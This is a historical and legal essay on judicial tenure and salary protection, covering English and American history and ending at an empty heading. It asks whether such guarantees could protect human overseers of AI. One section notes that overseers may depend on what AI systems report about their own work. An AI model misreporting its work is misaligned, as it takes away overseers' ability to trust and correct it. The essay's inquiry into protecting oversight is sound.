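# Judicial Tenure and Salary Protection, and Whether They Would Protect Human Overseers of AI

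## What tenure and salary guarantees do

Many countries give their judges legal guarantees of tenure and salary. The tenure guarantee prevents those who appoint a judge from dismissing the judge at will, and the salary guarantee prevents them from cutting the judge's pay. England secured judges' tenure in the Act of Settlement of 1701, and the United States wrote both guarantees into Article III of its Constitution. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985), all governments should secure judges' terms of office and "adequate remuneration" by law, and should remove judges only for incapacity or for behaviour that makes them unfit for the work. In principle, the same guarantees could cover other people whose job includes giving unwelcome answers to the powerful, such as those who oversee artificial intelligence (AI).

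Governments constantly go to court, and in most countries they also appoint and pay the judges. *The Value of Judicial Independence* (Klerman and Mahoney 2003), a study of England around 1700, identifies three kinds of case where this matters most: claims by people who have lent the government money, private disputes in which one side has political friends, and trials for treason and other political crimes. In each, a judge who fears losing the job has a reason other than the law to favor one side.

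### The basic terms

The appointing power is the person or body that chooses who holds an office, such as a monarch, a president, a government or a company. Under tenure at pleasure (in Latin, *durante bene placito*), the appointing power can end the appointment at any time and needs no reason to do so.

Tenure during good behaviour (*quamdiu se bene gesserint*) lasts until death, resignation or removal for misconduct. How well it protects judges depends largely on what counts as misconduct. In the United States, Congress can remove federal judges by impeachment for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", but by long practice it does not remove them for their rulings, as an essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, explains. If an unpopular ruling could count as misbehaviour, tenure during good behaviour would give judges little more protection than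 tenure at pleasure.

Tenure can be secure without lasting for life. In *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted tenure until a retirement age, for a fixed term or for a single task, as long as the appointing authority could not interfere in a "discretionary or arbitrary manner" before it ended.

Under for-cause protection, an official may be removed only for stated reasons. Legislatures use it mostly for the heads of public agencies. In American statutes the reasons are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Inefficiency is a wider ground than misconduct, so an official with this protection is somewhat easier to remove than a judge with tenure during good behaviour.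 The protection also comes from ordinary statutes, and in the United States it has recently lost much of its legal basis. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not give it to the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On the same day the Court upheld it for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank.

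A judge can be more or less independent in practice than these rules suggest. Formal (*de jure*) independence is what the law guarantees a decision-maker, and actual (*de facto*) independence is how free of pressure the decision-maker is in practice. Sir Edward Coke, an English judge of the early seventeenth century, had almost no formal independence but repeatedly defied King James I until the king dismissed him.

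Upper Canada, now Ontario, shows the opposite case. Its judges gained tenure during good behaviour in 1834. A year later, as *Judicial Independence in British North America, 1825–67* (2016) recounts, a committee of the colony's elected assembly complained that the judges were hardly safer than before. The executive had discretion over whether a retiring judge got a pension. It could also give judges and their families other paid posts, and the chief justice was already drawing £400 a year, on top of his judicial salary, as speaker of the upper house. The committee was attacking the colonial government generally, so its tone needs some discounting, but the pensions and the extra salary were real.

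### How an appointing power can apply pressure

An appointing power has six main ways to reward or punish a decision-maker: dismissal, pay, reappointment, promotion, working conditions and the powers of the office.

Dismissal is the plainest way to pressure a judge. Klerman and Mahoney call security of tenure "probably the most important ingredient" of judicial independence, and add that cumbersome removal procedures help, as do restrictive grounds for removal. A list of permitted grounds gives a judge little protection if the appointing power both makes the accusation and decides it. This is why the United Nations principles call for a fair hearing and, in most cases, an independent review of any decision to discipline or remove a judge.

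Control over pay can put similar pressure on judges less visibly. In *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court* (1997), a dispute over pay cuts for judges in several provinces, the Supreme Court of Canada warned that an unscrupulous government could use its control of salaries to influence "the course and outcome of adjudication". Pay cuts are the obvious way to do this, but the court also included raises, which a government can offer as a reward, and freezes, because a frozen salary loses value when prices rise. The same concern applies to pensions, which are pay received later.

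When an office has a renewable term, whoever controls reappointment can remove the holder without a dismissal, by letting the term expire. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, examined more than 28,000 cases that American state supreme courts decided between 1995 and 1998. Judges who needed a governor or legislature to reappoint them voted for government litigants more often than other judges did, and more so as reappointment approached, though the differences were not large. In states where the governor decides on reappointment, this tendency disappeared among judges serving their last term before compulsory retirement. This suggests that governors had not simply appointed people who sympathised with the government, since that sympathy would presumably have lasted through the final term.

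Promotion and postings work in much the same way, and they can influence a judge whose present job is safe. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001) measured the quality of the posts that about 400 Japanese lower-court judges received after deciding various types of case. Judges who deferred to the ruling party in politically charged disputes got better posts than those who did not, while issuing injunctions against the national government (orders to do something or to stop) led to worse posts.

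Working conditions cover staff, offices, leave, budgets and where a person has to work. Their importance is harder to judge. In Prince Edward Island, one of the provinces in *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court*, government administrators hired and dismissed the court's staff and kept it within a budget that the province set, while the judges controlled their own schedules and assigned cases among themselves. The province's appeal court found that neither the judges' lack of control over the budget nor the location of courtrooms near government lawyers' offices threatened independence, because neither bore directly on deciding cases. Klerman and Mahoney are more wary, and include perquisites such as the location and furnishing of offices among the things that a government should find hard to manipulate.

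Finally, a government can reduce judges' power without touching their tenure or salary. It can move important cases to another body, steer them towards friendlier judges or decline to carry out the judgments. As Klerman and Mahoney point out, rules on tenure and salary have little effect if courts lack the power to decide important cases, and judges always need other officials to enforce their decisions.

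The two guarantees cover a fairly narrow part of this list. They protect judges against dismissal and pay cuts. Tenure during good behaviour also removes the need for reappointment, since there is no term to renew. A determined government can still influence judges through promotion, raises, working conditions and the powers of the office.

### The expected cost of an unwelcome ruling

A simple calculation shows why the guarantees come as a pair. Suppose a judge is considering a ruling that the appointing power will dislike. In money, the expected cost of that ruling to the judge is

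chance of dismissal × yearly pay lost × years left in office.

Each year, a dismissed judge loses the judicial salary minus whatever the judge could earn elsewhere. A judge with 10 years left in office, a salary of 200 and outside earnings of 120 (in thousands of any currency) would lose 80 a year. If a ruling carries a 30% chance of dismissal, its expected cost to the judge is 0.30 × 80 × 10 = 240, more than a year's salary. If secure tenure reduces that chance to 1%, the expected cost falls to 8.

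If the salary doubles to 400 and the risk stays at 30%, dismissal would cost 280 a year, and the expected cost of the ruling rises to 840.

| Chance of dismissal | Salary | Outside earnings | Yearly pay lost | Expected cost over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 240 |
| 1% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 8 |
| 30% | 400 | 120 | 280 | 840 |
| 1% | 400 | 120 | 280 | 28 |

So high pay without secure tenure makes a judge more dependent on the appointing power. Klerman and Mahoney likewise argue that a high salary can lessen independence because it makes dismissal hurt more. The reason they give for paying judges well is that a poorly paid judge is easier to sway with a bribe, a pension or the offer of a more lucrative post. The table suggests that secure tenure allows judges to be paid well without making them much more dependent, since once the chance of dismissal is down to 1%, doubling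 the salary adds only 20 to the cost of an unwelcome ruling.

Secure tenure without protected pay fails for a related reason. Suppose the government cannot dismiss the judge but can cut the salary from 200 to 120. The judge again loses 80 a year and has no financial reason to stay. A 30% chance of such a cut means an expected loss of 240, the same as a 30% chance of dismissal, so an unlimited power to cut pay is close to a power to dismiss.

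The calculation is an illustration with invented figures, and it leaves out a good deal. Money lost in ten years' time matters less to people than money lost tomorrow. People value an office for its standing and its work as well as its salary, and some would not act against their conscience for any plausible sum, while others would do so for 8. The chance of dismissal has to be the *extra* chance that the ruling creates, because a judge whom the government means to dismiss in any case loses nothing by ruling honestly. The calculation is probably right about the direction of each change's effect.

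### What the guarantees do not attempt

Neither guarantee helps to choose good judges. An appointing authority that cannot punish judges afterwards can still choose people who already agree with it and will seldom need pressure. The United Nations principles therefore treat selection separately. They call for integrity, ability and legal training, and for safeguards against appointments made from improper motives. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, found that the rules on selecting and removing judges were the only formal protections that raised actual independence, and that they did so in combination. This suggests that a country that secures its judges' tenure but leaves appointment entirely in political hands may gain less judicial independence than it hoped for.

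The guarantees protect a judge who has misread the law as fully as one who has read it well, so they do not correct errors either. They have to protect both, because a government that could punish judges for mistakes would soon call the rulings it disliked mistaken. Appeal courts correct wrong decisions, and they can overturn a ruling while leaving the judge in office.

Tenure and salary guarantees also don't make judges brave. They reduce what a judge risks by deciding honestly, but a timid judge may still be unwilling to take the risk that remains. Coke decided honestly without any guarantee and lost his office for it. It seems sensible to design an office for people less brave than Coke, but a law can remove only some of their reasons to be afraid.

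### Human overseers of AI

A human overseer of AI is a person whose job is to test, approve, restrict, stop or judge AI systems or the companies that make them. Some are public regulators, who work for a state and may be able to demand information, impose fines or keep a system off the market. Others work inside AI companies, for example on a team that tests a new model and advises on whether to release it, so the company that appoints them also makes the product they judge. Outside evaluators work for independent institutes, auditors or universities, but often depend on a developer for access to the system they are examining, and sometimes for their fees. Like judges, all of them may have to give an answer that someone powerful does not want. Pressure can come from governments, which appoint regulators and may want an industry to grow quickly or a critic to keep quiet, and from AI developers,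 which have products to sell and control much of the evidence. It can also come from AI systems themselves, since an overseer may have to rely on what a system reports about its own work, or use one AI system to check another.

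## How English judges gained security of tenure

In the seventeenth century the English king chose and paid the judges of the three common-law courts (King's Bench, Common Pleas and Exchequer), and for more than half of the century he could dismiss them whenever he liked. By the 1670s the three courts had only 12 judges in total, so a few dismissals could change the character of the bench.

### Dismissals under the Stuarts

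Sir Edward Coke was a chief justice for ten years and spent much of that time in conflict with James I. As Brooke (2015) recounts in *The History of Judicial Independence in England and Wales*, Coke disputed the king's power to take cases away from the courts, and denied that a royal proclamation could change the common law or create a new crime. When the Attorney General, Francis Bacon, wanted to prosecute a man named Peacham for treason, he asked the four judges of King's Bench for their opinions one at a time. Coke objected that this was contrary to the custom of the realm, and he thought Peacham not guilty. The other three thought him guilty, the king went ahead with the prosecution, and a court convicted Peacham. James dismissed Coke in 1616. When Coke's successor was sworn in, the Lord Chancellor told him that Coke's fate was "to be remembered and feared of all that sit in judicial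 places".

Charles I dismissed two chief justices and suspended the head of the Exchequer court. He also regularly asked the judges in advance whether his plans were lawful, and the fear of instant dismissal tempted them to give the answer they knew he wanted. In 1638 a majority upheld ship money, a tax Charles was raising without Parliament's consent. Three years later Parliament impeached some of the judges responsible, so judges now risked punishment by either the king or Parliament.

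The dismissals were most frequent between 1674 and 1688. Brooke counts 11 in the last 11 years of Charles II's reign. His brother James II then removed 12 judges in less than four years, mostly, according to Klerman and Mahoney, because they would not accept his power to dispense with statutes, which meant exempting particular people from them. James also wanted the power to suspend statutes, so that they applied to no one. He wanted both powers mainly to benefit Roman Catholics, whom the Test Act kept out of public office. Parliament would not change the law, so he needed judges who would agree that a king could set it aside.

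On a bench of 12 judges, the average risk of removal was at least one in four each year under James and about one in twelve under Charles. The risk must have been much higher for a judge about to rule against the king.

The dismissals also undermined public trust in rulings that may have been sound. In *Godden v Hales* the court held that James's power to dispense with the Test Act was practically unlimited. Brooke thinks it "very strongly arguable" that this was legally correct, but James had just purged the court, and the public took the judges for his lackeys.

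The purges also failed to produce a fully obedient bench. In 1688 the Crown prosecuted seven bishops who had opposed James's use of the suspending power, and only one of the four judges firmly took the king's side. Another, Sir John Powell, told the jury that if the king had such a power "there will need no parliament". The jury acquitted the bishops, and James dismissed Powell.

### Good-behaviour commissions before 1701

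The monarch could give a judge secure tenure without a new law, by granting the judge's commission during good behaviour rather than at pleasure. Murrell (2017), in *Judicial Tenure and the Slowing of Legal Development in England, 1600-1800*, compiled scattered evidence on which judges held each type of commission. Both types were in use throughout the two centuries, at times for different judges of the same court. This variation later let him compare the work of judges with and without secure tenure.

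The judges of the Exchequer had good-behaviour commissions under the late Tudors and early Stuarts. Charles I granted them more widely in the early 1640s, under pressure from Parliament, and Oliver Cromwell continued the practice. Charles II did too at first, but he went back to appointing judges at pleasure in 1668, according to Brooke, or in 1672, according to Murrell. Secure tenure was also familiar among court officers below the judges. An English lawyer whom John Adams quoted, in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 1*, claimed that the courts' chief clerks and other notable officers held their places for life by the common law.

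| Period | Usual tenure of common-law judges | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 to early 1640s | At pleasure, with exceptions in the Exchequer | The king's choice |
| Early 1640s to about 1670 | During good behaviour | Pressure from Parliament, then the ruler's choice |
| About 1670 to 1688 | At pleasure | The king's choice |
| 1689 to 1714 | During good behaviour | The monarch's choice |
| 1714 to 1761 | During good behaviour, until the monarch died | Act of Settlement |
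| From 1761 | During good behaviour | Act of Settlement and the statute of 1761 |

Murrell adds that seventeenth-century monarchs who granted good-behaviour commissions generally respected them. If so, the weakness was that monarchs could choose which kind of commission to grant. Charles II could return to tenure at pleasure without breaking any law, and Brooke describes the change as unobtrusive. The reformers who came after James II therefore had the fairly narrow task of removing that choice.

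### From the Bill of Rights to the Act of Settlement

James fled in 1688, and Parliament offered the throne to the Dutch prince William III and his wife Mary. The day after the Commons resolved that James had abdicated, a committee drew up a list of grievances for the new king. The committee asked for judges to have commissions during good behaviour and fixed salaries "to be paid out of the public revenue only", and for a rule that nobody could remove or suspend them "unless by due cause of law".

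The Bill of Rights of 1689 did not include a provision on judicial tenure. Brooke mentions a suggestion that Parliament left it out by oversight, but Klerman and Mahoney report that a committee deleted it. Deletion seems more likely, given what happened to the next attempt to secure tenure.

That attempt was a bill "for ascertaining the Commissions and Salaries of the Judges". The Lords passed it with amendments on 23 February 1692, and the Commons accepted the amendments the next day. William came to the House of Lords that same day and, according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 15*, approved 44 bills. He refused the judges' bill with the customary formula, "Le Roy et la Reyne se aviseront" (the king and queen will consider it).

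William refused the bill even though he had already given his own judges good-behaviour commissions. Murrell suggests that one possible reason was money. The bill promised each judge £1,000 a year and charged it to the king's hereditary revenues, the income that belonged to the Crown without a grant from Parliament. Murrell also suggests that the judges themselves may have thought such independence improper. Klerman and Mahoney describe William as a known opponent of judicial independence. His own commissions are consistent with that description, since he could have been content to grant secure tenure and still have wanted to be free to stop.

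Parliament's opportunity came in July 1700, when the Duke of Gloucester, the only surviving child of William's heir, Princess Anne, died at the age of eleven. As Cavendish explains in *The Act of Settlement*, his death raised the prospect of a Stuart restoration. Parliament responded with a bill to pass the crown, after Anne, to the Protestant Sophia of Hanover and her descendants. William badly wanted the bill, and on 11 March 1701 the Commons added a clause about judges to it. Klerman and Mahoney found no sign that anyone had expected the clause, and they presume the Commons added it to this bill because William would have refused it as a separate one.

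In its first version, the clause allowed the removal of a judge at the request of "either house of Parliament". On 10 May the Commons changed this to both Houses. The change looks like a gain for the judges, who would now be harder to remove, but it probably came from people who wanted the clause to fail. The king's supporters moved on the same day to delete the clause altogether, and Klerman and Mahoney suspect that they hoped the Commons would reject a bill that no longer let it remove judges on its own. The Lords were partly allied with the king, so the new version also made it easier for him to appoint compliant judges and keep them in place. The Commons accepted the change, voted down the deletion, and passed the bill. William gave his assent on 12 June. (London share prices moved sharply around both the March and the May votes.)

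The finished clause required that judges' commissions "be made quamdiu se bene gesserint", which ended the monarch's choice between the two forms of tenure. It also required their salaries to be "ascertained and established", meaning fixed at a known amount. Finally, it allowed judges to be removed upon "the address of both Houses of Parliament", a formal request to the Crown.

Brooke regards this clause as much the same as the demands of 1689, but it left out two of them. It did not require judges' salaries to be paid from public revenue, which left open the question that had probably contributed to the failure of the 1692 bill. It also dropped the words "due cause of law". Parliament could ask for a judge's removal without first proving anything in court, and the clause listed no grounds for removal.

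### Gaps and repairs

The clause had no legal force for its first 13 years. It was one of several provisions that, in the official text of the *Act of Settlement (1700)*, were to apply only "after the Death of His Majesty and the Princess Ann of Denmark". (The official title uses the older way of dating statutes.) Both William and Anne appointed judges during good behaviour, so when the clause took effect on Anne's death in 1714, it confirmed a practice that was already 25 years old.

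A larger weakness was that lawyers understood a judge's commission to end at the demise of the Crown, meaning the death of the monarch who had granted it. The new monarch could then decide whom to reappoint. According to Murrell, Anne dropped two judges, George I three and George II one. Six in three accessions is few compared with James II's dismissals. But every judge knew that the heir to the throne might one day decide whether to keep him, and an heir can have political friends and enemies long before taking the throne. A statute of 1707 let judges stay on for six months after a monarch's death, but Klerman and Mahoney consider that it gave judges very little protection, because the new monarch could still dismiss them at will during those months.

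Soon after he came to the throne, George III told Parliament that judges' offices had ended at the demise of the Crown despite the Act of Settlement. In the speech, given on 3 March 1761 and printed in The Gazette, the official newspaper, he asked for a law to let judges stay in office when a reign ended. Parliament passed it without opposition. The King gave up little, because he had just granted the judges new commissions himself and only his successors could have used the power.

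According to New Zealand court papers of 1891, held in the National Library of New Zealand, the 1761 statute also charged the judges' salaries permanently on the Civil List, the revenue that Parliament granted to the Crown for the royal household and civil government. This made payment more certain but did not wholly separate the judges' money from the king's. Murrell finds that the royal household's funds still covered at least part of the salaries until 1786, when Parliament separated the household's spending from the government's, although he notes that another historian dates the separation to 1761.

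Parliament raised the salaries three times in the same period. In 1759 it added between £500 and £1,000 a year, in 1779 a further £400 to £500, and in 1799 it brought judges' pay to between £3,000 and £4,000. It paid for at least the first increase with dedicated stamp duties, which were bringing in more than the salaries required, according to the preamble to vLex's *Salaries of Justices of Chester, etc. Act 1772*. The Crown kept a role, since ministers told the Commons that the king approved each increase.

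Judges' salaries rose in 1759, when George II was 75 and judges could still lose their posts on a change of monarch. For a short time, they had more to lose at the next accession than ever before. The statute of 1761 removed that danger, and later salary increases did not bring it back.

These Acts raised judges' pay but did not make them fully independent financially. Judges still took fees from litigants, and some sold court offices that they had the right to fill. In 1825 Parliament raised the ordinary judges' salaries to £5,500 to compensate them for giving up this income. It cut the salary to £5,000 in 1832. Because the salary had not risen since then, the judges were unenthusiastic when the government asked them to take a pay cut during the depression of the 1930s.

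Throughout the eighteenth century, the king could still decide whether a retiring judge received a pension and, largely, how much it would be. The assembly committee in Upper Canada complained of much the same power over judges in 1835.

The Act of Settlement did not apply to the Lord Chancellor, who presided over the Court of Chancery and was also the political head of the legal system. He continued to serve at the king's pleasure, yet he had considerable control over how other judges lived and worked, even those with secure tenure. Judges travelled on circuit to hear cases outside London, and the Lord Chancellor could send a judge who had displeased him to Wales when he might have hoped for Norfolk. Murrell reports that Lord Chancellors used such methods well into the eighteenth century.

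Irish judges did not gain security of tenure until an Act of 1782. Ireland's courts closely resembled England's, but its judges held office at the Crown's pleasure, and under Queen Anne the Crown dismissed them freely. The Ulster Historical Foundation's *Law and Order* suggests that the difference mattered little in practice once the Hanoverian kings were established, although it remained a constitutional grievance until the Act.

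### Removal on address

Removal on address begins when one House, usually the Commons, votes for an address asking the monarch to remove a judge. If the other House agrees, the monarch decides whether to act. Parliament repealed the original clause for England and Wales in 1881 and for Northern Ireland in 1950, but section 11(3) of the Supreme Court Act 1981 contains the same rule in modern language.

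Parliament has used the procedure only once, against Sir Jonah Barrington, judge of the High Court of Admiralty in Ireland. His court held money from the sale of abandoned ships until the owners' and salvors' claims were settled. According to the address in *Sir Jonah Barrington*, in Hansard, the published record of debates, the Commons found that he had taken £500 9s. 2d. from the proceeds of one ship, the *Nancy*, and £200 from those of another.

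Ministers had first tried to get Barrington to resign quietly. He had lived in France for years and left his work to deputies. In 1828 William Lamb, the minister responsible for Irish business, wrote to him that a parliamentary inquiry "might probably be rendered unnecessary by your resignation of your office". Barrington offered to resign if Lamb would state that he was not leaving for fear of an investigation, and asked for a larger pension than usual. Lamb gave him no hope of the larger pension but told the Commons that Barrington meant to resign from the most honourable motives. Barrington never resigned. The more damaging evidence about the ships' money began to come out in May 1828, and in 1830 the government brought the case to the Commons.

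Barrington's counsel, Thomas Denman, addressed the House on 22 May 1830 and confined himself to procedure. According to Hansard, he argued that Parliament should wait for a jury's verdict before removing a judge, and that the government had other ways to get a verdict, such as a criminal prosecution. If a select committee's report were enough, he argued, any minister who wanted to give a judge's place to someone else would need only to obtain such a report, and no judge "would be safe against the attacks of a Minister".

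Sir Robert Peel, a leading minister, replied that a judge could be unfit for office without having committed a crime. His examples were gross immorality, absence from the country, pretended illness and the infirmities of old age. In these cases he would vote for removal on a "moral conviction" of the judge's unfitness, without waiting for strict legal proof. Another minister pointed out that if Parliament needed a jury's verdict before removing a judge, there had been little reason to pass the Act of William III.

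Peel's position seems the better reading of the clause, which lists no grounds and doesn't mention a trial. It is also alarming, as Denman saw. The evidence against Barrington was strong and included orders in his own handwriting. He had passed up two earlier invitations to answer it, and the House refused to delay any longer for witnesses. The Solicitor General explained that the government, out of compassion for Barrington's age and poor health, had not prosecuted him. A member who supported Barrington answered that he "wished to brave it". So the only judge Parliament has removed on address lost his office without the criminal trial he had asked for.

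When the Commons approved the address, a member asked Peel whether the king would still consider the matter for himself. Peel said the king would, as in every other case. The Crown therefore kept a formal discretion to refuse an address, but could no longer begin a removal on its own.

Other judges have survived serious complaints. Two select committees condemned the Irish Chief Baron, Standish O'Grady, for increasing his fees, but the Commons declined to act. In 1906, as Brooke relates, 347 members asked for time to debate the conduct of an English judge, Sir William Grantham, in a disputed election case. Members spoke strongly about his political prejudices but then withdrew the motion without a vote. No English judge has ever lost office on an address.

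The Act of Settlement thus moved the power to dismiss judges from the Crown to Parliament. Judges became much safer, because the king and his ministers now had to persuade both Houses, in public, to remove one, and in 1701 the Houses often disagreed with the king and with each other. The protection is weaker when the same people control the government and both Houses. Parliament can also change the rule by ordinary statute, and Brooke points out that the Commons could now, in theory, do this over the Lords' objections after a limited delay. He puts more trust in constitutional custom and in a public that understands why judges should be independent.

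## From colonial grievance to Article III

The Act of Settlement did not extend to the American colonies. As Ely relates in *Judicial Impeachments and the Struggle for Democracy in South Carolina* (1977), the Crown regularly instructed its governors there to appoint judges at pleasure, and it struck down colonial laws that would have given judges the same security as those in England. Many colonists came to believe the Crown was deliberately trying to make the courts obedient.

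### Tenure at pleasure in the colonies

According to *Massachusetts and the Judges* (Black, 1985), the policy was originally meant to protect judges from governors. From 1672 the Crown told governors not to remove judges without cause, but it kept its own power to dismiss them. Colonial assemblies began to press seriously for tenure during good behaviour with a Jamaican law in 1751, and the Crown became stricter in response.

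The Crown's reasons are clearest in a dispute over New York's judges, who had briefly obtained good-behaviour commissions in the 1750s. In 1761 the lieutenant governor, Cadwallader Colden, rejected an assembly bill to secure their tenure, but two months later he wrote to London that he might have to give way. His letter alarmed the Board of Trade, which advised the king on the colonies. The Board set out its objections in a report, *To the Kings most Excellent Majesty*, which is now in the archive Documenting the American South.

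The Board pointed out that English judges had gained settled salaries along with secure tenure. Colonial judges had no settled salary, so few able lawyers wanted the work and governors often had to appoint whoever was willing. If such a judge held office during good behaviour, the governor could not replace him when a better candidate appeared. Assemblies also controlled the judges' pay and had raised or withheld it according to how the judges behaved, so secure tenure would free the judges from the Crown but leave them dependent on the assembly.

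This argument has considerable merit, but Pennsylvania in 1759 and South Carolina in 1768 passed laws that offered judges secure tenure and salaries, and the Crown rejected both laws. Black infers from this that the Crown wanted more than to offset the assemblies' control of pay. The Board had hinted at this when it warned that the change would lessen the colonies' "just Dependence" on the mother country.

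On 9 December 1761, nine months after speaking in favour of secure tenure for English judges, George III forbade his governors to grant it to colonial judges. His *Instructions to Arthur Dobbs concerning the tenure of judges in North Carolina* required commissions to be "during Pleasure only" and provided that a governor who assented to any law on judges' tenure would lose his post.

The draft of this order, MosaicNC's *Draught of an Instruction for the Governors of Nova Scotia*, lists Nova Scotia and twelve other colonies but not Massachusetts. Under the Massachusetts charter, the governor appointed judges with the consent of an elected Council, and the judges' commissions mentioned neither form of tenure. How secure the judges were was therefore open to dispute, and in 1772 the Crown gave the colonists a reason to dispute it.

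### The Massachusetts salary dispute

The Massachusetts legislature, the General Court, granted the judges' pay one year at a time. According to the editorial commentary on Hutchinson's letters in *Boston Opposes Independent Salaries for the Judges*, the legislature sometimes withheld payment when it disliked the judges' decisions. Peter Oliver, the chief justice, later complained that the assembly had once cut the judges' allowance by £37 10s. and had created two new counties, which added 100 miles to their travels. Oliver had many grievances against the assembly, so his account of its motives may be unfair.

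In 1767 Parliament allowed the Crown to pay colonial judges from duties on American trade. In July 1772 the Crown offered £400 a year to the chief justice of the Massachusetts Superior Court and £200 to each of the four other judges. Governor Thomas Hutchinson had been chief justice and had often complained about the pay. He thought the offer too low for the four junior judges and asked for another £50 each.

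Hutchinson underestimated the opposition. When the Boston town meeting asked him whether the reports of Crown salaries were true, he replied that this was not a proper subject for a town meeting. The town then set up a committee of correspondence to put its case to the rest of the province.

On 14 December 1772 the town of Cambridge met to discuss the salaries. The moderator was William Brattle, a militia general who had been a popular critic of British policy but now unexpectedly defended it. He said that judges with Crown salaries would be "independent both upon the king and the people". He offered to debate the point with anyone, and named John Adams, a Boston lawyer. Adams answered with seven newspaper essays, and Brattle replied to the first. Their exchange, *On the Independence of the Judges*, is mainly about whether judges had any legal right to their offices and pay.

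Brattle thought the common law gave every judge an office for life, even if his commission did not say so, and that he could lose it only after a fair trial and a judgment that he had behaved badly. He cited lawyers who had taken the same view in an English case of 1693, *Harcourt v Fox*. He also pointed out that William III had granted good-behaviour commissions before any statute required them, and argued that William was unlikely to have begun his reign by breaking the law. Brattle supposed that the new salaries would be equally secure, because secure tenure would be worthless if the king could take away judges' salaries "and starve them".

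Adams replied that the salaries could only be at pleasure, because the Crown's power to pay American judges came solely from the Act of 1767, which did not allow it to grant a salary for life or during good behaviour. On tenure, he quoted Sir Edward Coke and older writers to show that most English judges had held office at the king's pleasure for centuries. Coke had also recorded an opinion that judges ought not to lose their places without just cause, but Adams thought this irrelevant because the question was what the Crown had "legal power to do". James II had dismissed four judges before the *Hales* case, and people had complained bitterly but had not denied that he was entitled to do it.

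Some of Adams's points were weaker. He stressed that Chief Justice Holt, who had a good-behaviour commission from William, took a new one from Queen Anne, and thought this showed that Holt had no right to the office for life. Brattle answered, sensibly, that every such commission ended at the demise of the Crown. He also called Adams's view of the law "Tory principles", and it does look odd for a critic of the Crown to argue so hard that the Crown could dismiss judges. Adams said he wished Brattle were right, but he wanted to warn people who thought the judges were already safe. In a later account, *Independence of the Judges, 1773–1774*, he described the danger as judges depending on the Crown "for Bread as well as office".

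Adams was probably right about the law as the Crown understood it. Around June 1773 Lord Dartmouth, the minister for the colonies, drafted an offer to Massachusetts. If the House permanently established adequate salaries for the judges, the king would stop paying them himself and grant them commissions during good behaviour. The draft appears among the letters of Hutchinson and Dartmouth in *The Sting of Ministerial Displeasure*. Dartmouth would hardly have drafted this offer if he thought the judges already had such tenure.

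The offer would have given Massachusetts judges both guarantees that English judges had. Hutchinson later wrote that people had received it favourably but that the growing troubles made it useless. It may not have suited the House anyway, since in 1762 one of its committees had recommended tenure during good behaviour but concluded that permanent salaries were "not of publick utility". The House was keener to protect judges from the Crown than from itself. Black likewise thinks the whole dispute was mostly about who should control the judges. She knows of no suggestion that the Crown meant to vary the salaries as a reward or punishment, as assemblies had done.

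### The attempt to remove Peter Oliver

Early in 1774 the House demanded that each judge promise to refuse the Crown's money. Four of the five gave in. Hutchinson reports in *The Final Confrontation on the Judges' Salaries* that one of them told the governor he had done so only because his wife, children and property were at the mercy of the populace.

Oliver refused. In his reply, *Peter Oliver to the House of Representatives*, he wrote that in 17 years as a judge he had lost more than £3,000 because his salary did not support his family and he had neglected his own business. He had asked earlier assemblies for relief and had tried to resign. He did not dare refuse the king's grant without the king's permission. Because the grant lasted as long as he lived in the province as chief justice, he regarded it as held during good behaviour and thought it would not bias him.

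Adams suggested impeachment, a procedure in which the House of Commons accused an official and the House of Lords tried the case. He argued that the Massachusetts House and Council had the same powers. The House adopted articles of impeachment by 92 votes to 8. In these, which survive as the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Articles of Impeachment against Chief Justice Peter Oliver*, the House called the £400 salary "a continual Bribe". It also mocked Oliver for having come to the bench from trade and farming without any legal education. (The Board of Trade had complained of just such appointments, and blamed them on poor pay.)

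The House did not accuse Oliver of deciding any case wrongly. Hutchinson denied that the Council could try him, and ended the session before it did. But jurors then refused to serve while Oliver, the chief justice, stood accused, and he did not dare to travel with the court. By September 1774 the Superior Court had stopped sitting in Boston, and in practice Oliver could no longer do his job, though neither the king nor the governor wished to dismiss him.

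Two years later, the colonists complained in the Declaration of Independence that the king had made judges "dependent on his Will alone" for their tenure and for "the amount and payment of their salaries". The tenure complaint applied to most of the colonies, while the salary complaint fitted Massachusetts best. The colonists did not mention that their own assemblies had also used pay to influence judges.

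### Good behaviour in the Constitution

After independence, states differed in how far their judges depended on the legislature. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 promised the state's highest judges permanent salaries and gave them tenure during good behaviour, but it also allowed their removal on address by the legislature. In 1789 Adams was still complaining that many states elected their judges every year, which he called "an awful defect in any Constitution".

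The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia chose tenure during good behaviour with little disagreement, but they argued about whether to add removal on address. Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5* records that on 27 August John Dickinson of Delaware moved to let the executive remove judges "on the application by the Senate and House of Representatives", which was close to the English rule. Gouverneur Morris objected that it was a contradiction to let judges hold office during good behaviour and yet be removed without a trial.

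Roger Sherman saw no contradiction, since English law contained both rules. James Wilson answered that the combination was safer in England, where the Lords and Commons were unlikely to agree on removing a judge. The two American houses might easily agree, which would leave judges at the mercy of whichever faction prevailed. John Rutledge added that the Supreme Court would have to decide disputes between the national government and the states, so the national legislature should not be able to dismiss its members. Dickinson replied that two houses chosen in such different ways would not combine improperly. Only Connecticut voted for his motion, and his own state voted against it.

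The delegates therefore adopted the English form of tenure but not the English method of removal. Under Article III, judges of the Supreme Court and of the lower federal courts "shall hold their Offices during good Behaviour". The same sentence contains the Compensation Clause, which protects their pay. The Constitution does not define good behaviour or provide a separate procedure for removing judges, who are subject to impeachment like other civil officers.

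### Hamilton's argument for secure tenure

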